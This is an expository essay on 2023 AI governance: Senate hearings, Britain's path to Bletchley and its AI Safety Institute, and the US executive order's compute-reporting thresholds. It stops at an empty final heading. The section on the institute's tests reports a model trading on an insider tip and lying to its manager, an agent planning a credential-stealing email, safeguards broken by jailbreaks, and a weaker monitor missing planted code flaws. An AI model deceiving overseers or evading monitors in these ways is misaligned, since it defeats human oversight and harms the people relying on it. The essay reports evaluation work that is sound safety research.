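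Blumenthal took all this seriously but went further than the evidence. He said he thought the witnesses all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but they did not. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for AI that could help with biological weapons, and Bengio replied that human-level AI might take a couple of decades. In May Blumenthal had mistaken a warning about extinction for one about unemployment. By July he was imagining an AI that would develop a pandemic virus on its own or poison Washington's water supply. He wanted an agency that would license developers and fund research into countermeasures, including against systems that resist being turned off. Like the witnesses in May, he did not think a pause would happen.

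Hawley's priorities were "workers, kids, consumers, and national security". His idea of a dystopia was two or three corporations controlling AI and acting as governments. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, and contractors in Kenya who had earned as little as $1.46 an hour cleaning up ChatGPT's training material. He said little about extinction. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) aimed to collect all remarks about global security risks, and the two it found from Hawley were about corporate power and whether the Senate would act.

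The two senators agreed about what to do but worried about different things. That made their alliance easier to form, but also weaker evidence that the Senate had accepted the scientists' argument. Only four senators spoke at this hearing, on a day when many were still flying back to Washington.

### Did the companies want to shut out competitors?

Dick Durbin of Illinois said in May that he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". They may have expected to gain from it, since OpenAI could afford months of compulsory testing and a small rival might not. Marcus, sitting next to Altman, called this problem regulatory capture and described rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and that he would rather let people sue. That autumn Andrew Ng, a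 prominent AI researcher and investor, accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

Altman answered that the rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers, and mostly exempt start-ups, academic researchers and open-source developers. This meets only part of the objection, because an exemption for small models stops protecting a start-up once it tries to build a large one, which is when it becomes a serious competitor to OpenAI.

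The better reply is that people with no AI company to protect asked for much the same things.

| Witness | Employer in 2023 | Licences for powerful models | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Marcus | None; retired from New York University | Yes, after a safety review | Yes |
| Montgomery | IBM | Possibly, for some | No, though she softened under questioning |
| Amodei | Anthropic | Asked for compulsory tests instead | New or existing, as long as it was fast |
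| Bengio | University of Montreal | Yes | Yes |
| Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Yes | Yes |

The companies disagreed among themselves, and the harshest proposals came from the professors. Russell said the recalls he proposed could put a company out of business. Bengio wanted to keep profit-making firms out of research on defences. He also wanted governments to stop the release of open models once they became dangerous, which would benefit Anthropic and OpenAI, though he described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source.

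Both academics had interests of their own, since they were asking for public money for their kind of research. But the table makes it hard to argue that the companies invented licensing for their own benefit. Licensing might still have benefited them, depending on where a law set the threshold and who ran the tests. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, told the witnesses in May that any new agency would fail without enough money and scientists, because "you guys will run circles around 'em". Fortune (2025) described Altman's testimony two years later as "worlds away" from what he had said in 2023.

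### A framework and a forum

On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To keep a licence they would have to test models before release, manage the risks and report serious incidents. The outline also called for export controls and for a right to sue AI companies over harm. Blumenthal had listed licensing and independent testing as possible rules in July, and letting people sue was Hawley's main interest. The two had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, which shields social media platforms from liability for what their users post.

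The framework was stricter than Altman's proposal, since he had not wanted licences for models as weak as GPT-4. It was a non-binding outline, and Congress had not turned it into law by the end of the year.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, ran a larger effort with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. That autumn they invited experts to nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, on subjects from copyright to elections. The eighth, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer set aside one hour for the long-term risks and another for solutions.

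Bengio and Russell gave statements again, according to the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for dangerous models, also gave statements. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended, whereas in 2016 MIRI had only sent written comments to the White House. Ng also attended, as did Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and had opposed limits on open-source models. Others came from robotics, biosecurity and the study of technology's effects on society. Axios (2023) had also expected someone from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation.

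Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the fullest sceptical argument. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) objected above all to the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had made popular that spring. She thought such language polarised people and hindered careful work on the risks. She compared it to newspaper warnings that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, which did not happen.

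The comparison is less reassuring than it looks because AI researchers have nothing similar to what physicists had, as Russell had told the Senate in July. Physicists could check the black-hole fear against well-tested theory and against the cosmic rays that have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years.

Omaar was a declared sceptic, but she still told senators that the government should prepare for general AI. She wrote that policymakers could not know whether the experts warning about it or those dismissing it were right, so she proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of general AI, design tests for it, watch for signs that somebody had built it and plan what to do then. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. This was much weaker than requiring a licence, but close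 to the monitoring that Brockman had requested in 2016.

Schumer's conclusions were mild. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) called AI "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning it can do great good or great harm, and thought competition among open-source developers might improve safety under certain conditions. According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, he told reporters that the panel had been calmer than many of the experts who speak about threats to civilisation. The four hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, later listed the eighth forum in their policy roadmap under a new title, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

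After the last session, Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not say which, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Schumer promised next steps soon.

The Senate therefore ended 2023 at the lowest level of uptake, attention, though it gave the subject far more of it than in 2016. Congress had reached a higher level a year earlier with its disaster-planning act. Blumenthal had accepted the danger in words, but he spoke only for himself, and the Senate as a body never did the same. The framework aimed at binding rules, the highest level, but only two of the hundred senators had signed it.

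## How did Britain go from a light-touch white paper to Bletchley and a state testing institute in seven months?

In March 2023 the British government wrote in a white paper that it would be premature to regulate models like the one behind ChatGPT. By early November it had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and opened a state body to test the most advanced models. That put it at state capacity, two levels above where the US Senate ended the year. But its policy on regulation barely changed. Ministers began to talk openly about catastrophe and pay for expertise, but they left companies free to release what they liked.

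### The white paper

On 29 March 2023, the UK technology department, led by Michelle Donelan, published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, or formal statement of proposed policy. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. It proposed no new regulator and, at least initially, no new law. Donelan wrote in the foreword that "rushing to legislate too early" could burden businesses.

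The white paper mentioned existential risk in a box about risk assessment. A new central team would watch for dangers that no single regulator covered, including unlikely but severe ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The next paragraph explained that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, called the passage encouraging in its published response. The government had said much the same in its 2021 strategy, so the white paper again acknowledged the concern without promising more than continued monitoring.

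The white paper was firmer about foundation models, the general-purpose models trained on vast amounts of data that include large language models. It said that regulating them specifically would be premature and might stifle innovation. But the same passage suggested that the government could monitor how much computing power developers used to train them, possibly through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". President Biden imposed a duty of that kind seven months later. Nobody had offered Congress anything so specific in 2018, but British officials now had a workable rule in their own document and chose to consult on it.

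### From adoption to safety

On 24 April Donelan and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit. The UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, describes a mostly industrial purpose. The money would fund infrastructure for foundation models and buy AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The press release cites research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. It also says Britain should be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but treats safety mainly as a way to make people trust the technology enough to use it.

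Sunak received Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at Downing Street on 24 May, eight weeks after the white paper. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his guests by saying he wanted to talk about the risks, and asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety didn't publish that statement until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or TIME's two unnamed sources may have combined two conversations.

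The official record is less vivid but more reliable. In the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the prime minister and the CEOs jointly reported that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In March the government had left existential risk to a future monitoring team, but now the prime minister was discussing it with the heads of AI companies and saying so publicly. The statement did not mention a summit or access to unreleased models, though TIME traces both to this meeting.

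The government announced the summit on 7 June, while Sunak was visiting Washington. On 12 June, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, told technology companies that the three firms would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. He also said that, with the taskforce's £100 million, Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. In April, the same £100 million was going to pay for infrastructure and public services, so the taskforce's purpose had changed before it had a chair.

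Sunak filled that post six days later with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In April, Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race towards "God-like AI", the phrase Hodan Omaar later complained about to the Senate. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

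The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that the technology department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the team had more than 50 years of collective experience in frontier AI research. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the taskforce was given its new name that September to acknowledge its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security.

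Several recruits came from organisations that had long worried about catastrophe, including the Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. People with these concerns had sent written comments to the White House in 2016, and in 2023 the British government gave some of them jobs, a budget and intelligence officials to work with.

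### What "early or priority access" meant

Nobody had settled what "early" or "priority" access meant when Sunak used the phrase. "Early" access might come six months before release or the day before, and "priority" access might not require companies to share anything before release. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted a week later that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. TIME reported that officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and that a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the government had obtained.

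The government asked for the models' weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own secure computers, study its internal workings and retrain it. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If one government got the weights, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon saw that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

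They still had to keep the companies from seeing the government's questions, because a company that saw them might adjust its model to pass the tests while hiding the danger. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. Geoffrey Irving, later the institute's chief scientist, explained how testers worked around that last restriction. They could ask for detailed experimental advice about a harmless virus, because a model that can give it could do the same for a dangerous one. This measures what a model knows, but testers have to check separately whether it would refuse the dangerous request.

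The government could not have insisted on much more, because it had no law it could use to penalize a company that refused. Officials also believed that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than winning the argument about model weights.

### Testing instead of legislation

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society in London. The government published its analysis of AI's dangers the same day, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) first covers weapons, terrorism and crime, then the possibility that humanity might lose control of a superintelligent AI completely, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", though Sunak told people not to lose sleep over it.

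He also said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. But he did not want to rely on companies "marking their own homework", so the government would learn to test the models itself.

In 2017 Musk had similarly advised the governors that government should learn first and make rules afterwards, but Sunak also funded that learning. Sunak's argument for waiting is sound for detailed safety standards, since nobody in 2023 could say what score on which test should keep a model off the market. It is much weaker against a reporting duty, which his own white paper had suggested and which would have helped give the government the understanding it lacked.

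### The Bletchley Declaration, clause by clause

About 150 officials, executives, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The countries agreed the declaration on the first day.

The declaration begins with the benefits of AI. It then turns to systems already in use in areas such as housing, employment and justice, and says that governments need to address fairness, bias and privacy, among other problems. It calls all of these issues "critically important", and discusses frontier AI only after that.

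The two sources of danger in the frontier clause are intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase is a diplomatic reference to loss of control, vague enough to cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a system that nobody can switch off. The declaration says these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, and it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Its sentence on catastrophic harm includes both "deliberate or unintentional" harm, so the signatories accepted that a catastrophe might happen without anyone wanting it. They did not say how likely this was or when it might happen.

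In the next clause, governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing international bodies and future summits. They should also consider the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase that closely resembles the language of the British white paper. Countries may classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws.

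The Bletchley Declaration says that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The governments that signed it "encourage" these companies to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous abilities, but the declaration sets no penalty for those that decline. It also supports help for developing countries.

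Under the closing agenda, countries will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each will develop its own policies in response, such as safety tests and more expertise in government. They also resolve to support a network for research on frontier AI safety and "look forward to meeting again in 2024". The text gives no other date for future action.

Besides extinction, the declaration also leaves out superintelligence, a pause, licences, a limit on training compute and military uses of AI. A country could have signed it, changed nothing at home and plausibly claimed to have kept its word. Participants were blunter in the summit's private sessions. The chair's summary lists loss of control among the dangers they found "particularly pressing", alongside misuse and sudden leaps in capability.

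China therefore gave up little by signing, but it did endorse the same words about catastrophe and control as the United States. Sunak had defended inviting China by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Opponents of AI rules in Washington often argue that China would race ahead regardless. The declaration doesn't refute them, since it restrains nobody, but it makes it harder to say that Beijing does not recognise the danger. The wording was probably weaker because 28 governments with very different laws had to accept every clause.

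### The other agreements

| Output | Who took part | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | Recognition of catastrophic risk and a promise to cooperate |
| State of the Science report | The countries attending | A scientific review of frontier AI, chaired by Bengio |
| Testing statement | Ten countries and the EU, without China, and leading AI companies | Plans to collaborate on testing models before and after release |
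| AI Safety Institute | Britain, with partners elsewhere | A permanent government testing team |

The testing statement came from a smaller meeting on the second day, whose participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the chair's summary, the government described the result as an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The statement itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. Participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in the ability to carry them out. No company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date, or to hold one back if it failed.

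Sunak modelled the report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Bengio would lead a group of academics, advised by a panel of experts nominated by the participating countries. The UK government said in the institute's founding paper that the group would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. That restriction made it easier for governments that disagreed about regulation to support the project. The group published an interim version in May 2024, with 30 countries involved, and the project became the *International AI Safety Report*.

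Some people at Bletchley wanted more. The UK government's summary records several suggestions that the participants put off to later summits:

- Give the companies' voluntary promises a legal footing.
- Presume that some models are dangerous until their developers prove them safe.
- Let governments test models early in training, well before release.
- Require an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

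The presumption of danger would have reversed the burden of proof. Under Britain's system, a company could release any model unless an existing law forbade it, and the testers had to find any danger.

### What the institute tested

The institute took over the taskforce's safety research when it opened on 2 November. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the work on using AI in public services stayed in the technology department. The organisation therefore no longer pursued the aims that had dominated the April announcement. Its mission was now to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

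Its early tests for loss of control looked for specific abilities, such as deceiving human operators, copying itself without help and adapting when people tried to intervene. In AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute described experiments that it and its partners had prepared for the summit:

- Biology: researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent in two years.
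- Safeguards: with the company Faculty AI, the team tried to get models to help with tasks that could be misused. Simple prompts broke the safeguards immediately, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours.
- Autonomy: the research group METR told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. It planned the scam, researched the student and drafted an email, but could not finish setting up an account to send it from.
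- Deception: Apollo Research had a model manage a fictional company's shares under financial pressure. It acted on an illegal insider tip 70 percent of the time, and often lied when its manager asked about it.
- Oversight: Redwood Research set a weaker model to check code from a stronger one, which had planted flaws on purpose. The weaker model missed about half of them.

AISI described these as demonstrations for policymakers. The share-trading case was one artificial scenario and does not show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. The cyber research, with the security firm Trail of Bits, relied on experts' judgement and did not compare novices with and without an AI model. It found only a limited number of tasks in which a model might help a novice attacker. The biology result shows a steep trend, but a model that answers exam questions may still be little help in a laboratory.

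Still, the work turned a speculative argument into measurements that an official could understand. Brockman had asked Congress in 2016 and again in 2018 to measure AI progress, and the British government was now doing so.

In May 2024 the institute published the first results from its own round of model testing, which covered chemistry and biology, cyber-attacks, safeguards and the ability to act as an agent (AISI, 2024). Some models answered expert questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training, but they struggled with harder cyber challenges and long sequences of actions. All the models tested remained vulnerable to simple "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that the institute had tested five models and identified them only by colours, such as red and purple.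 Customers therefore could not find out which model was the least secure.

The team had grown quickly by then. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth counted more than 30 technical researchers. The team had also released Inspect, a free software tool that other governments and companies could use to run such tests.

### What it could not compel

The institute had no legal power to demand a model, see its weights, publish a company's secrets or delay a release. In spring 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let it test their models before release. According to a summary of the report in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, only Google DeepMind had given such access, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 without doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

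Outsiders could not easily judge how bad this was, because the institute kept most of its testing confidential. In its May report, the institute said it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the companies. But the Bletchley statement had promised so little that a company could have shared nothing without clearly breaking it.

Access did improve, and TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people familiar with the Gemini test said the institute had found no significant new risks. In joint tests with its American counterpart, the institute found that people could routinely get around the safeguards on a version of Claude.

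Outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies changed anything as a result, because the institute often kept that confidential too. The institute also could not certify a model as safe. Irving said the science was not strong enough to rule out all the risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies. He told TIME that the institute wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, and that it had little choice while their participation was voluntary.

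This is a weakness, but a government that cannot test a model would struggle to enforce a safety law about one. Britain had built the testing capacity that an AI regulator would need, though it had no such regulator. The institute was also working on thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that might one day trigger stricter rules.

### Did the summit neglect present harms?

Many critics thought Sunak had chosen the wrong dangers. On the eve of the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals wrote to him that the event focused too much on remote existential risks and gave too little room to the workers and communities AI already affected. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, made a similar point in London on the day the summit opened. She suggested that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is existential for an older person.

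The critics' worry was practical as well as moral. Ministers have limited time, and a company might rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than its treatment of workers or its use of other people's data. Many of the groups that signed the letter were not at Bletchley, though the heads of the largest AI companies were.

The official reply was that governments could work on both frontier and existing risks. According to the UK government's summary, participants noted that the two were "not mutually exclusive", and many wanted to tackle them together. The institute did some work on existing risks. In one of its summit experiments, it asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. When the teenager's parents were described as affluent, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time. When they were described as less affluent, it did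 so 13 percent of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian.

That demonstrates bias well, but it does not fully answer the critics. The government created a well-funded institute focused mainly on severe risk, while people harmed by an unfair algorithm still had to rely on existing regulators with no new powers. But ministers had settled on that light-touch approach in March, before they showed much interest in catastrophe, and there is little reason to think they would have passed a law against biased algorithms without the summit.

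In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether doomsday stories make the public care less about present problems. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate social harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. However, reading a headline takes almost no time, whereas a minister who spends a week on one danger has a week less for the others.

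## What did the US executive order require, and how much of it concerned catastrophe?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of very large AI models to tell the US government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. Developers did not need the government's permission to release a model. Roughly 15 percent of the order's instructions dealt with dangers that could become catastrophic. The rest covered subjects such as hiring, immigration, discrimination, privacy and jobs. Still, the reporting duty went further than anything Britain or the Senate did that year, because it was mandatory.

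### What the companies had already promised

On 21 July, three months before the order, seven companies made eight promises at the White House. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, names the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and describes the promises as non-binding.

The first promise had the most to do with catastrophe. The companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which gives the full text, calls for close attention to whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it could find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems or copy itself. The companies also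 promised to share information about dangerous abilities with each other and with governments, and to guard the weights of unreleased models against theft. Their other promises included labels for AI-generated images and audio, research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and everything else already on the market, so they changed nothing about the products people were using that summer. The text named nobody to decide whether a new model qualified and set no penalty for breaking a promise. The White House called the promises "only a first step" and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement.

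The order made part of the July promises a legal duty. It applied to any company conducting or planning a large enough training run, not just the seven that had volunteered. But the promises were stronger in one respect. The companies had said they would test their models and publish the results, whereas the order only made them report test results to the government. Until the government had written guidance on testing, a developer had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, so a company that had done no testing would have had no results to hand over.

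### The definition of a dangerous model

The order calls the models it is concerned with "dual-use foundation models". According to the text in the Federal Register, such a model learns from broad data, generally without people labelling that data first. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such risks:

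- Weapons of mass destruction: the model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei had given the Senate much the same warning about biology in July.
- Cyberattack: the model enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets.
- Evasion of human control: the model permits people's control or oversight to fail "through means of deception or obfuscation".

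The third example comes close to loss of control, but it could mean either that the model itself deceives the people in charge of it or that a person uses the model to deceive them. It is still more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's "unintended issues of control". Five years after Representative Barbara Comstock called loss of control far-fetched, a president cited something very like it as a reason to demand information from companies.

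A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting the dangerous ability. That was sensible, given how easily the British taskforce was breaking such safeguards.

### Who had to tell the government what

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing one of these models or had shown that it intended to. The company had to describe:

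- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it kept them secure;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

These tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until that guidance existed, the company had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether the model could copy itself. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

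Commerce began on 26 January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that day that companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model". That was an exaggeration, because almost all language models fell far below the order's threshold.

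The White House announced that it had met all of the order's 90-day deadlines, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). But researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who tracked the order line by line, marked the reporting duty as only "in progress" because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to comply. They also noted resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress.

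In September 2024, Commerce proposed replacing the survey with a permanent system (Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). A company would email the bureau every quarter about any qualifying training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company with no further activity to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

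Commerce estimated that the paperwork would take the companies a total of about 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two or three people. It put the number of companies above the thresholds at "between zero and 15", a strangely wide range for an agency that had already surveyed the industry, though it may have been protecting what companies had told it. The law required Commerce to keep the answers confidential, so the reports alone would not inform the public.

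### A Cold War law

The president needed legal authority to impose a duty to report, and he drew it from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described the act as a "73-year-old national security law". Congress passed it during the Korean War to make sure that American industry could supply the armed forces.

According to the Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2024), the Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain information, reports and records from any person when he needs them to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

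The order relied on one of the Defense Production Act's milder powers. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, distinguishes Title VII, which Biden used, from Title I, which contains the act's "core compulsion power". Title VII let the government ask a company whether its model could help build a weapon, but not keep the model off the market if the answer was yes.

Commerce had to explain why it was using a law about military supplies to monitor AI models. It argued that manufacturers of tanks, aircraft and missile launchers were already using AI, and that an unreliable model in such equipment could kill people. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for hostile groups that might use AI to develop weapons. Commerce therefore presented the danger that a model might copy itself as something defence suppliers need to know about.

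Some critics thought this stretched the law too far. The National Taxpayers Union listed the AI order among recent "overreaches" and said the act's recent use should prompt reconsideration in Congress (*Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt …*). The objection seems weaker against the January survey, which resembled the industry studies the act explicitly allows, than against the open-ended quarterly reports. But the act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and help for critical infrastructure, which a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would threaten.

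### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

A developer can't know for certain how dangerous a model will be before training it. The order therefore set thresholds for who had to report based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. These thresholds were temporary, and the Commerce Department was supposed to update them regularly.

A company with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second in total. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. These chips are roughly like Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, which has a theoretical maximum of about 10^15 operations a second but runs well below that in practice.

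| Subject of the report | Threshold | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | 10,000 of these chips for about 290 days |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same chips for about 7 hours |
| Computing cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second | About 100,000 of these chips |

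The company in the example would have to report its model but not its cluster, which has only a tenth of the capacity that triggers reporting. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because even a fairly small model that specialises in proteins or DNA might help someone design a pathogen.

Commerce's 2024 proposal specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which AI chips spend most of their time doing, counts as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have reported half its true total. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, which would have let a company avoid reporting by splitting its chips between two buildings.

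### Which models crossed the line?

No general-purpose model from 2023 is known to have reached 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. That much computation would have kept the 10,000 chips busy for two months. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released that December, took about 5 × 10^25, or half the threshold. Inflection-2 took a tenth, according to its developer. The Gemini estimate is imprecise, so the true figure may be closer to the threshold or even above it.

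In Epoch AI's data, the first model to pass the threshold was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order. Companies also had to report training that was under way or planned, so the duty may still have applied to some of them before then. But it probably never applied to a general model that the public could use.

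One model did cross the lower threshold for biological models in 2023. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identifies it as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was trained on protein sequences using about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap trained it on 768 chips between January and June. Commerce's later proposal covered only people and organisations in the United States or subject to its law, so it seems not to have covered the clearest example of a model above either threshold.

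The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose another test, the reporting threshold was also 10^26 operations, with no lower threshold for biology.

Epoch also found a gap in the biological rule, which applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, and they would still make up a minority of its data. The model would fall below the general threshold and outside the biological rule, even though it might be as capable in biology as a specialised model that had to be reported.

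That gap is one example of a wider weakness, which is that the order defined dangerous models by what they could do but used the amount of computing in their training to decide which ones to monitor. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would fit the definition, yet its developer would not have to report it if training had taken only 10^25 operations. Sam Altman had preferred a threshold based on abilities but had conceded that one based on computing power was easier to use.

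The rule had to work within 90 days, so it mattered a lot that it was easy to use. A company can calculate its training compute in advance, and an official can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. The high threshold also spared small companies, but it meant that in the first year the government learned more from the duty about the models companies were planning than about those already in use.

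### How much of the order was about catastrophe?

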